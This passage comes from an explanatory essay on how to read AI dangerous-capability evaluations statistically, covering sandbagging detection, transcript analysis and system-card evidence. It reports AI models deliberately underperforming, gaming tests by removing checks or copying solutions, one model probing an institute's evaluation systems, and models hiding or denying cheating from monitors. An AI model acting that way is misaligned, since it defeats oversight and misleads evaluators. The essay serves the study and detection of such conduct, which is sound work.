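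The problem also arises outside simulation methods. Marin and colleagues observe that many fields publish summaries instead of raw data because of confidentiality, storage or ownership. Luciano, Robert and Ryder (2023), in *Insufficient Gibbs Sampling*, give Eurostat and the World Bank as examples and show how to simulate complete data sets that match a published summary exactly. Their method estimates the summary Bayes factor more accurately than approximate Bayesian computation does, but the correction factor is still missing. They warn that the result may not converge on the right model.

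An evaluator comparing the two models can compute the Bayes factor from the full data and publish it. Marin, Pudlo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Likelihood-free Model Choice* that the exact posterior probabilities of the competing models are a sufficient summary for choosing among them. But such a summary, like the likelihood ratio for two simple hypotheses, is no use to a reader who later thinks of a third explanation.

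### A low score with two explanations

*Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is a rival explanation for any reassuring result on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose an AI model passes 10 items on a test with ten easy items and ten hard ones. One explanation is that its ability is limited and its results follow the Rasch model, with the odds of passing an easy item 16 times the odds of passing a hard one. An AI model that passes 80% of the easy items would then pass 20% of the hard ones. The other explanation is that the AI model could pass every item but deliberately fails each with the same unknown probability. The total score is sufficient for ability under the first explanation and for the rate of deliberate failure under the second.

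Once the total is known, the second explanation makes all 184,756 possible patterns of ten passes equally probable. The first makes a pattern 16 times as probable for every pass that moves from a hard item to an easy one. The correction factors are:

| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | Factor in favour of limited ability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 37 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0091 |

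Eight easy passes and two hard ones favour limited ability by 37 to 1, while five easy and five hard passes favour underperformance by 110 to 1. These factors do not depend on the AI model's ability, its rate of deliberate failure, or anyone's priors for either. A report would show all four rows as "10 of 20".

Even on a longer test, the total score could not distinguish underperformance of this kind from limited ability, because either can produce almost any average score. By Marin and colleagues' theorem, separate averages for the easy and hard items would distinguish them. Underperformance of this kind gives equal averages on both sets, which limited ability can do only when the scores are close to 0% or 100%.

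This comparison relies on a guess about how the AI model underperforms, and that guess can be wrong. Clinical psychologists have long detected feigned memory loss by guessing that people who feign it will avoid answers they know. Someone who knows none of the answers to 50 two-option questions should get about 25 right, and has a 0.3% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Here even the total score can distinguish feigning from ignorance, because ignorance cannot produce an average below chance.

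Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, instructed three small language models to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects, with hypotheses registered in advance. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the chance rate of 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did score lower, but it did so by concentrating 58% of its answers in two of the ten answer positions. On physics questions whose correct answer was in the position it chose most often, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

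When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, the two models that had ignored the first instruction scored well below chance in most subjects, and as low as 2.4% in one, so at least these two could avoid correct answers. Cacioli suggests looking for a shift in answer positions when testing models of this size. A list of right and wrong marks would not reveal that shift, so a reader would need to see which option the model chose on each question. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking whether the pattern of responses is valid before interpreting the score, a general rule taken from clinical questionnaires.

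### Response patterns on eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests such pattern checks on a much larger scale. The study collected responses from up to 192 AI models to eight benchmarks, with just over 5,000 usable items. The benchmarks measure safety rather than capability. They test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones that look harmful, and tells the truth.

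Before checking individual AI models, the researchers had to choose a statistical model, and that choice affects whether a total is sufficient. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, so under the 2PL the plain number of successes loses evidence on each of them. The Akaike information criterion, which applies a small penalty for each extra parameter, also favored unequal discriminations on all eight. The Bayesian information criterion applies a larger penalty and favored equal discriminations on seven. The paper attributes this to the penalty on the 200 to 1,300 extra parameters, and notes that the estimated discriminations within each benchmark vary about tenfold.

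The study also found evidence of more than one ability. It estimated each AI model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the differences, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and two explained 69%. Three factors, which the paper labels refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. A separate analysis of the individual items supported at least two abilities. For AI models left out of the fit, a second ability improved predictions of their responses by 14,718 nats, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286.

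If the 2PL has three abilities instead of one, a sufficient report needs three weighted totals, because each item can respond differently to each ability. In a single average, opposite results can even cancel out. AI models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on the benchmark of harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses indiscriminately and one that helps indiscriminately could therefore have similar averages across those benchmarks.

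The study then checked whether each AI model's pattern of responses was plausible, using a *person-fit* statistic. This takes the log-probability of the observed pattern at the model's estimated ability, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. A low value means that the model failed items it should have passed and passed items it should have failed. The statistic measures exactly the part of the data that the weighted total leaves out. In the 2PL,

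h(x) = exp(−Σaᵢbᵢxᵢ),

and two patterns with the same weighted total have the same estimated ability. Their person-fit values can then differ only through h.

To test the check, the researchers told an AI model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This made the model look safer than usual, so the experiment is only an analogue of a model hiding its ability. The instructions changed the model's behaviour on every item in some runs and on only some items in others. The researchers flagged any run whose person-fit value was below a cut-off that also flagged 10% of 171 ordinary AI models.

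| How the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Selectively, first method | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Selectively, second method | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The detection rate for selective changes was at least 80% with each of three wordings of the instructions. However, each combination had only 10 or 11 runs, and 8 detections in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

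A flag is far from proof. With the two selective methods combined, the check flagged 93% of altered runs and 10% of ordinary models, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 9. If one AI model in twenty behaved this way, a flagged model would have about a one-in-three chance of being one of them. Wrong answer keys, refusals and grading errors can also produce strange patterns, so a reader would have to rule these out first.

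The check also relies on the estimated item parameters. When researchers split the AI models into two halves and fitted the statistical model to each half separately, the 25 most discriminating items on one benchmark in the first half kept on average only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second. Adding prior distributions for the parameters raised this to 68%.

### Why uniform underperformance needs other evidence

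An AI model that deliberately performs worse on every item can produce the same pattern of marks as an honest model of lower ability. When it does, h₁ and h₂ in the identity above are equal, so the correction factor is 1 for every pattern. The complete list of marks then separates the two explanations no better than the total does, and running more items from the same test doesn't help.

The evidence has to come from outside the test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared each AI model's ability on a short test of 40 items with an earlier estimate for the same model. The comparison flagged 84% of the runs in which the behaviour changed on every item. Combined with a second check, it flagged 94–97% of runs of every kind. The comparison requires a trustworthy earlier estimate, which a newly trained model doesn't have.

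Prompted underperformance is probably easier to detect than strategic underperformance. An instruction such as "be cautious" tends to change a model's responses crudely, and the paper warns that a scheming model could vary its responses in less detectable ways. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform, and another team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. Brief training on the task restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too.

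Patterns of item results can also show whether the tested model is the one that users receive. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found 41 pairs of AI models that a 40-item ability test could not separate on any benchmark. In the median pair, the two models' responses were still graded differently on 1,052 items. The researchers also retested one online service after two months, and its results had changed on 33.6% of the items in one benchmark, compared with about 2% expected by chance. An evaluator who had kept only an ability estimate could not have made that comparison.

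### Checking a model with the data it leaves over

An evaluator needs the data that a sufficient summary leaves out to check the statistical model, even though those data don't help estimate ability if the model is right. Given the summary, their distribution under the model has no unknown parameters, so the evaluator can compute how surprising they are without knowing the ability.

Take six successes in fifty attempts. If the attempts are independent and have the same success rate, the chance that all six successes fall in the same half of the testing is

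2 × C(25, 6) / C(50, 6) ≈ 2.2%.

An evaluator who finds this has reason to ask whether something changed halfway through. The calculation needs no prior and no rival model. Similarly, if three runs produce six errors in total, the probability that all six fall in one run is only 0.4% under the Poisson model. A rival model helps the evaluator interpret this result, since the same event has a probability of 11% under the geometric model.

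The evaluator should choose the check before looking at the data, because any list of marks looks odd in some way. A check can also detect only those departures from the model that change its result. Comparing the two halves would miss a grader that wrongly fails one success in five at random, since this lowers the success rate without creating a pattern in the order of the marks.

Transcripts also contain data that the marks leave out. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included dangerous-capability tests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's description of a "lightweight" check in which an AI model looked for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from those tests. Mowshowitz objects that such a check depends on the tested model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning, and expects this to stop working when it matters most.

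## Experiments on what transcripts add to scores

If marks are sufficient for ability, the rest of the transcript adds no evidence about ability. Researchers can test this by collecting transcripts that all have the same mark and checking whether a reader can still tell strong AI models from weak ones. Hamada, Yeon and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks.

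### Telling models apart by their correct answers

Hamada and colleagues used old benchmark results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity to simulate saturation. For each half-year, they chose up to eight AI models as *targets* and used the models of the preceding half-year as *references* of known ability. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. They sampled up to 100 saturated items in each domain and kept only the transcripts of correct answers. They then tried to predict each target's ability on the remaining, harder items, estimating that ability with a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model with a fixed guessing floor.

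The researchers compared four ways of using the transcripts. In *pairwise judging*, a language model judge reads two correct transcripts of the same task and predicts which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders. Comparisons between references show how closely its choices follow real differences in ability. The researchers use this to estimate a target's ability from its wins and losses against the references. In *absolute scoring*, the judge rates one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. The other two methods have no judge. One predicts ability from features that a program can count, such as length, hedging words and tool calls, and the other from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text.

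The baseline uses no transcripts and predicts that every target will have the average ability of the references. The main results cover 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026:

| Method | Mean squared error | Mean log-likelihood ratio against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | – |
| Countable features | 0.86 | −0.26 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.01 | −0.21 |
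| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.68 |

Pairwise judging had less than a fifth of the baseline's error, and its log-likelihood ratio was significantly above zero (p = .005). Embeddings and absolute scoring also had significantly lower squared errors than the baseline. But none of the three weaker methods had a significantly positive log-likelihood ratio, a measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does.

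The gain from pairwise judging was clearest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In both domains the models work through many steps with tools. Pairwise judging also had the lowest error in science and mathematics, but its log-likelihood ratios there were not significant.

Hamada and colleagues removed one kind of content at a time and found that the useful information was concentrated in the models' written reasoning and tool calls. Its position in the transcript mattered less. Any one third of a coding transcript was enough to beat the baseline, although in cybersecurity only the last third was. Developers of closed models usually hide the reasoning, which is a problem for outside evaluators. But even with all reasoning removed, pairwise judging beat the baseline on each of six closed models tested on coding, including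 Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A judge can pick the right model for a poor reason. On one physics question that Hamada and colleagues reproduce in full, the judge preferred the stronger model's answer in both orders because it contained an explicit derivation. The derivation had a mistake, which the judge missed in both orders and when it scored the same answer separately.

The method failed badly in mathematics in early 2025, when the first targets with extended reasoning appeared. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others, and the predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability too low. Removing the reasoning text roughly halved their error, to 3.37, which was still far above 0.24. Over all eight targets, pairwise judging did slightly worse than the baseline (3.97 against 3.41). Underrating a model is the dangerous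 kind of error for a capability threshold, and the judge made it just when a new training method had made models much more capable.

### What the experiment proves about sufficiency

The experiment is direct evidence that pass marks are not sufficient for ability. Every transcript the judges saw had the same mark, but the text still helped predict which models would do better on harder items.

One detail of the design needs care, though. An item counted as saturated even if some weaker references or targets failed it, so the full list of marks on those items could also have separated some of the models. Hamada and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only items that every reference and target had solved, so that the marks really were identical. The error of pairwise judging, as a share of the baseline's, changed as follows:

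| Domain | Solved by the three strongest references | Solved by every model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 19% | 40% |
| Mathematics | 32% | 81% |
| Science | 33% | 118% |
| All four | 19% | 49% |

Most of the gain remains in coding and cybersecurity, but it disappears in science, perhaps because the science transcripts are short and contain less to compare.

The baseline is also very easy to beat, because it contains no information about individual targets and assumes that new models are no better on average than those of the previous half-year. In the study's ability estimates from all the coding items, the average rose by about 1.2 units between early and late 2025. Adding the same rise again to predict the early-2026 models would have removed about 87% of the baseline's squared error on those estimates, without using any transcripts. Pairwise judging removed 93%.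 The late-2025 coding models are better evidence that transcripts improve predictions. Their abilities varied so much that predicting the same value for all eight would have given a mean squared error of at least about 0.6, while pairwise judging had an error of 0.17.

The log-likelihood ratio in this study compares two forecasts of a model's ability, whereas a threshold decision needs a ratio that compares two hypotheses about that ability. Each method produces a probability distribution for a target's ability, centred on the method's prediction and with a width based on its errors for the references. The ratio divides the density that the method gives to the ability later measured by the density that the baseline gives to it. An average log ratio of 0.68 nats means that pairwise judging typically gave the measured ability about twice the density that the baseline did.

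A forecast can improve by this amount without helping the decision. Suppose two forecasts are both normal distributions centred on the true ability, and one is half as wide as the other. The narrower forecast gains log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the threshold equals the true ability, both forecasts give the model a 50% chance of being above it.

A transcript can contain evidence that no one can reliably extract. A judge's verdict is a summary of the transcripts, so the three weaker methods may have missed evidence that was there. Predictions sometimes got worse as the judge read more items, which Hamada and colleagues attribute to systematic errors that build up instead of averaging out. The judge also needs recent models for comparison. When the researchers predicted the science ability of early-2026 models, the error was 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year and 10.39 with reference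 models from 2023.

### Passes and failures that mislead

Hamada and colleagues studied what a transcript adds to a correct mark. Transcripts can also show that a mark is wrong, or that it is right for the wrong reason. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples from evaluators' reports and from hundreds of logs they read themselves.

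To see the effect on the evidence, take again the invented task with success rates of 60% above the threshold and 30% below it, where a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a failure 0.57. Now introduce one of three faults, equally common at both levels of ability:

- *Shortcut:* in a fifth of the attempts that it can't solve properly, the model gets a pass by a shortcut.
- *Refusal or broken tool:* a quarter of attempts end before the model has tried the task.
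- *Grading bug:* the grader rejects a quarter of correct solutions.

| Fault | Mark | Ratio from the mark | Ratio once the transcript shows what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Pass | 1.5 | 2 if the solution was genuine, 0.57 if it was a shortcut |
| Refusal or broken tool | Failure | 0.71 | 0.57 if the model tried and failed, 1 if it never tried |
| Grading bug | Failure | 0.71 | 0.57 if the solution was wrong, 2 if it was right |

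A pass gained by a shortcut can therefore count against the higher ability as much as a failure does, and a correct solution marked as a failure counts in its favour as much as a pass does. A reader who has only the marks but knows how common the fault is can use the third column.

Faults that depend on a model's ability can do more damage. If models above the threshold refuse half of all attempts and pass 60% of the rest, while models below it never refuse and pass 30%, both groups pass 30% of the time overall, and no number of pass/fail marks can distinguish them.

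All three faults occur in practice. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its evaluation logs for shortcuts. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that require the model to find a secret string, three of GPT-5's passes came from finding a solution online, as did one of o3's. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by removing checks from the code or writing special cases for the tests. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common.

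Later models also try shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

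*Refusals* lower scores. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec (2025) studied 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the transcripts showed that the institute had been underestimating the models, because some refused outright, others quietly stopped working on the task, and both counted as failures. *Broken or missing tools* also lower scores. Researchers at Transluce, a research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing software packages missing from the standard set-up.

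*Grading bugs* can also cause large errors in scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite one that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a set of software tasks. On another benchmark, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on how it scored cheating attempts. Under METR's usual rule, which counts them as failures, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reported that discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Each rule assumes a different likelihood ratio for a cheating attempt. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and discarding it assumes that the attempt contains no evidence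 either way. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. A reader with the transcripts could at least examine how far the model had got before it cheated on each attempt.

Whether a shortcut should count also depends on the ability in question. One task in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench required GPT-4o to crash a server through a particular known vulnerability, but it crashed the server by flooding it with random data. Flooding is a real form of attack, so the pass is some evidence of an ability to do harm, though not of the ability the task was meant to measure. Copying a published solution is much weaker evidence, because a new target has no published solution to copy.

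### An airline benchmark with 25 flawed tasks

Kirgis and colleagues' own case study uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an AI agent deals with a simulated customer and must follow the airline's written policy. They examined the logs of 13 agents and judged that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine tasks the expected answer conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeded five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

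These two averages imply that the agents achieved five successes on only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks, so those tasks contributed almost nothing but failures. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 50 tasks, and the question is whether its success rate on sound tasks is 40% or 20%. If all 50 tasks are sound, the result favours 20% by about 97 to 1. If 25 of them are impossible, the agent has passed 10 of the 25 sound tasks, which favours 40% by about 14 to 1. Repeating all 50 tasks would not reveal the error, because the agent would fail the impossible ones again.

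One weakness of the correction is that it could only raise scores. The researchers started from tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse. They then looked for flaws only in failed attempts, so they would have missed passes that should have been failures. Their main protection against bias was to check each task by hand, which involves judgement. A team at Amazon that had examined the same benchmark agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks.

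The transcripts also showed a difference between agents that the scores did not. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### Would better benchmarks make transcripts unnecessary?

Most of these examples come from badly built tests, so arguably evaluators should fix the tests instead of reading the logs. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a properly built benchmark would not need this kind of checking, but they argue that nobody can anticipate every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer and agents more capable.

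Experience so far supports them. CAISI did not realise that a configuration file contained a Cybench solution until agents found it. Developers can close such loopholes, as CVE-Bench's developers did with several of theirs, but only once they know about them. The saturation study adds a reason that does not depend on faulty tests, because its judges found evidence of ability in correct solutions. Harder items would reduce the need for that evidence by letting scores separate the best models again, at least until those items were saturated too.

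Cost is a more serious objection, because an evaluator with a fixed budget could spend it on more attempts instead of on reading. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than the extra runs. That is plausible when the marks may be systematically wrong, as on the airline benchmark. If the marks are sound and the main problem is a small sample, more attempts may be the better use of the budget.

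### Reading transcripts by machine

Few evaluators can read every transcript themselves. Many of the 6,390 transcripts in Wynne and Ududec's study were longer than 10,000 words. Reading a sample takes less work, but CAISI warns that it may miss infrequent behaviour. A random sample of 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts would have had a 59% chance of missing all five improper passes.

Evaluators therefore use language models to read transcripts. CAISI gives three models the transcript, its score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples. Each model outputs its findings and a confidence from 1 to 10, and the system flags the transcript if the average confidence is at least 5. People then checked each reported case of successful cheating. They did not check every unflagged transcript, so some cases may be missing.

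Building a good machine reader takes some work. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out why models had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench. Some transcripts contained refusals, but a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many of them because the models refused in many different ways. A language model given written definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, did much better, matching a researcher's labels on 99% of 400 transcripts. When the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

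Accuracy can be much lower when the question requires more judgement. Kirgis and colleagues asked two language models to find the flawed airline tasks, and compared the answers with their own list of 25:

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Flawed tasks found | Sound tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

Both found nearly all the flaws, but an evaluator who dropped every flagged task without checking would also have discarded about a third or more of the sound tasks.

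Dubois and colleagues list other known weaknesses of machine readers, which may favour longer answers or answers from models like themselves, overlook details in the middle of a long transcript, or report things that are not in it. The researchers advise asking the reader to cite the passage it relies on and repeating the validation whenever its underlying model changes.

In the saturation study, pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, while absolute scoring cost $2 to $7. Pairwise judging on a tenth of the items cost about $6 and still beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity. These sums are small for a developer, but dangerous-capability tests can produce far longer transcripts, and people still have to check the results.

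To judge whether a model cheated on a test, a reader needs the record of its actions as well as its reasoning. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI's automated monitor had access to both the actions and the reasoning for most of the models, but may still have missed some cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

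## What published reports contain, and what a sufficient report would need

Readers outside a company can rarely examine transcripts, so they depend on what the company publishes. Two decisions from late 2026 show what these readers can expect. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In November, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

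### Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5

Anthropic reached its verdict on Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Across its chemical and biological tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. Anthropic had also based its verdict on Mythos 5.1 partly on a comparison, writing that the model did not significantly improve on the disqualifying weaknesses of its predecessor, Mythos 5.

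The comparison is only as informative as the evidence about Mythos 5.1, which its system card presents in varying detail:

| Evidence about Mythos 5.1 | Published | Missing from the card |
|---|---|---|
| Virology exam | Mean score, with a 95% interval | Number of trials, marks on each question |
| DNA design test | 1 of 10 pathogens, with a single success | Number of attempts at each pathogen |
| RNA design test | Eight attempts, plotted one by one unless below the human median | Scores of the runs below the median |
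| Viral shell test | Eight attempts in each of five conditions, all plotted | Results for each of the 1,000 sequences |
| Expert ratings | Each reviewer's rating of a scenario | How experts would rate a CB-2 model |
| Disqualifying weaknesses | Descriptions | How often each one occurred |

The RNA test comes closest to a full record. The model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of further sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, which built the test, has given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Every model made eight attempts, and the chart omits runs that fell below the human median, so a reader can count the points to find how many are missing. If one is missing, the reader can calculate its score by subtracting the sum of the other seven from eight times the plotted mean.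 If two are missing, the reader can recover only their sum.

One of the model's eight attempts at prediction beat the best human participant. This isn't strong evidence of exceptional ability, because if the model's scores and the participants' scores came from the same distribution, the highest of the 65 scores would be the model's with probability 8/65, or about 12%. The model's typical performance is more informative, and on prediction it exceeded the 90th percentile of the human scores. Anthropic sensibly applies its benchmarks to the mean rather than the best run.

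Anthropic has also changed which measures it reports. Before Mythos 5, its cards gave the prediction score for all sequences and the score of the best design. Anthropic then added two measures because they separated recent models better: the median score of the designs, and a prediction score for the top 5% of sequences alone. Choosing measures after seeing results can bias a report, but the bias here is small because Anthropic still publishes the old measures and applies its benchmarks to them.

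A software change to the virology exam had a more visible effect. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 with the new software, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. A reader could check this with each model's marks on each question under both versions, but not with the averages alone.

Even complete scores would not be enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, because the reader also needs to know how probable those scores would be for a model that had crossed CB-2. Anthropic's benchmarks, such as the experts' average on the virology exam, show when a result is notable, but not what result to expect from a CB-2 model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about the next model in the series, agreeing that it falls short of CB-2 but asking what higher number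 would have triggered the threshold.

The next card, for Mythos 5.2, contains some counts. In one exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. "13 of 16" would be a sufficient summary if the participants answered independently, but people who worked in the same team may well have answered alike. Nobody has said, though, how many of the 16 would give that answer about a CB-2 model.

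Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a large change that happens in small steps. Suppose a success rate rises from 10% to 30% over four releases, five points at a time, and evaluators make 50 attempts with each model. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect any single step less than a fifth of the time, but it would detect the change between the first model and the last about 80% of the time. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing each new model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

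### Deciding on weaknesses instead of scores

Mythos 5.1 passed the benchmark for notable capability on the viral shell test, and Anthropic concluded that it matched top performers on the RNA test. These automated scores alone might have made it look close to CB-2. However, Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it based its decision on four weaknesses that experts and other testers observed. The model rarely had new ideas. It showed poor strategic judgement, accepting the user's framing and giving over-optimistic plans. It sometimes misrepresented what a paper had found. It also gave unhedged estimates and laboratory plans that ignored stated constraints.

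Observations of this kind are evidence, and readers could weigh them if the report gave a count. To use invented numbers, suppose a model above CB-2 would produce a valuable new idea in 30% of sessions with an expert, and a model below CB-2 would do so in 5%.

| Sessions with a new idea | Likelihood ratio in favour of "below CB-2" |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2.5 |
| 0 of 10 | 21 |
| 1 of 10 | 2.6 |

The phrase "rarely produced new ideas" could describe any of these rows. The difference between "rarely" and "never" matters a great deal, because one good idea in ten sessions removes most of the evidence that ten sessions without one would have provided.

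The ratio also depends on which version of the model the experts used. They generally worked with an earlier version without the usual refusals. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version and says this modestly reduces its confidence. If that version would have had a new idea in only 15% of sessions even with underlying abilities above CB-2, the ratio for ten sessions without a new idea falls from 21 to 3.

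Some of the human evidence pointed the other way. In a planning exercise, two plant pathologists and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in using language models to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The pathologists' teams scored slightly higher, but the strongest microbiologist team beat one of them on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise concluded that the microbiologists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, although the pathologists still noticed technical details that the others missed.

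Five teams are too few to establish much in either direction. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten. So even if they had taken the top two places, the result would have favoured "specialists always win" over "no difference" by only 10 to 1.

The expert ratings varied too. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, the biologists' median rating for the model was 2. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given any model a 4. This supports the verdict, but how strongly depends on how many experts have rated how many models, and on how readily they would give a human a 4.

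### OpenAI's decision on Astra and Sol

OpenAI announced both verdicts in one sentence, which Mowshowitz quotes. Astra is the first model the company has released that meets the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess that threshold from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers tell which tests OpenAI based its decision on and which it added for context.

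Linking scores to the threshold is again the hard part. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI defined High capability in self-improvement as an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. That definition does not determine how probable a given test score is. To turn a score into a likelihood ratio, a reader needs to know how models that have this effect would score and how models that fall just short of it would score.

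The different verdicts show that OpenAI considered Astra's evidence stronger than Sol's, but not how much stronger. For example, in the earlier test of fifty attempts, where models above the threshold succeed 20% of the time and models below it succeed 5% of the time, a developer might declare the threshold met at six successes.

| Successes, first model | Successes, second model | Verdicts | Ratio between the two models' likelihood ratios |
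|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | Meets, does not meet | 4.75 |
| 12 | 1 | Meets, does not meet | about 28 million |

The published verdicts would be the same even though the models in the first row may well be equally capable and those in the second almost certainly are not.

OpenAI does not yet have even an indicative threshold for a concerning result in one of its biological tests, according to a passage reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). In the test, an exercise by Sequitur Research, Astra had to carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work without help. OpenAI classes the test as exploratory, which is reasonable for a new test, but the result cannot count as evidence for or against danger until someone proposes what a dangerous model would do in it.

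Both companies limited the harm a wrong verdict could do by applying stronger safeguards than their verdicts required. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the general-release versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to Sol as well as Astra. A developer that considers missing a dangerous ability worse than raising a false alarm would do the same. This caution also makes the published evidence more useful than the verdict, because the safeguards depend on how likely a dangerous ability is as well as on whether the company has declared a threshold crossed.

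### Evidence that only reviewers see

Published reports omit some of the evidence. Anthropic assesses its automated research threshold partly through internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its work, and it redacted many of these from its August risk report as sensitive.

External reviewers who see non-public documents sometimes reach different conclusions than a public reader would. METR (2026) used such documents to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In October 2026, METR published a review of the August report's section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had argued in that section that catastrophic harm from known misalignment was likely to be mitigated, and had described its monitoring of internal use in an appendix.

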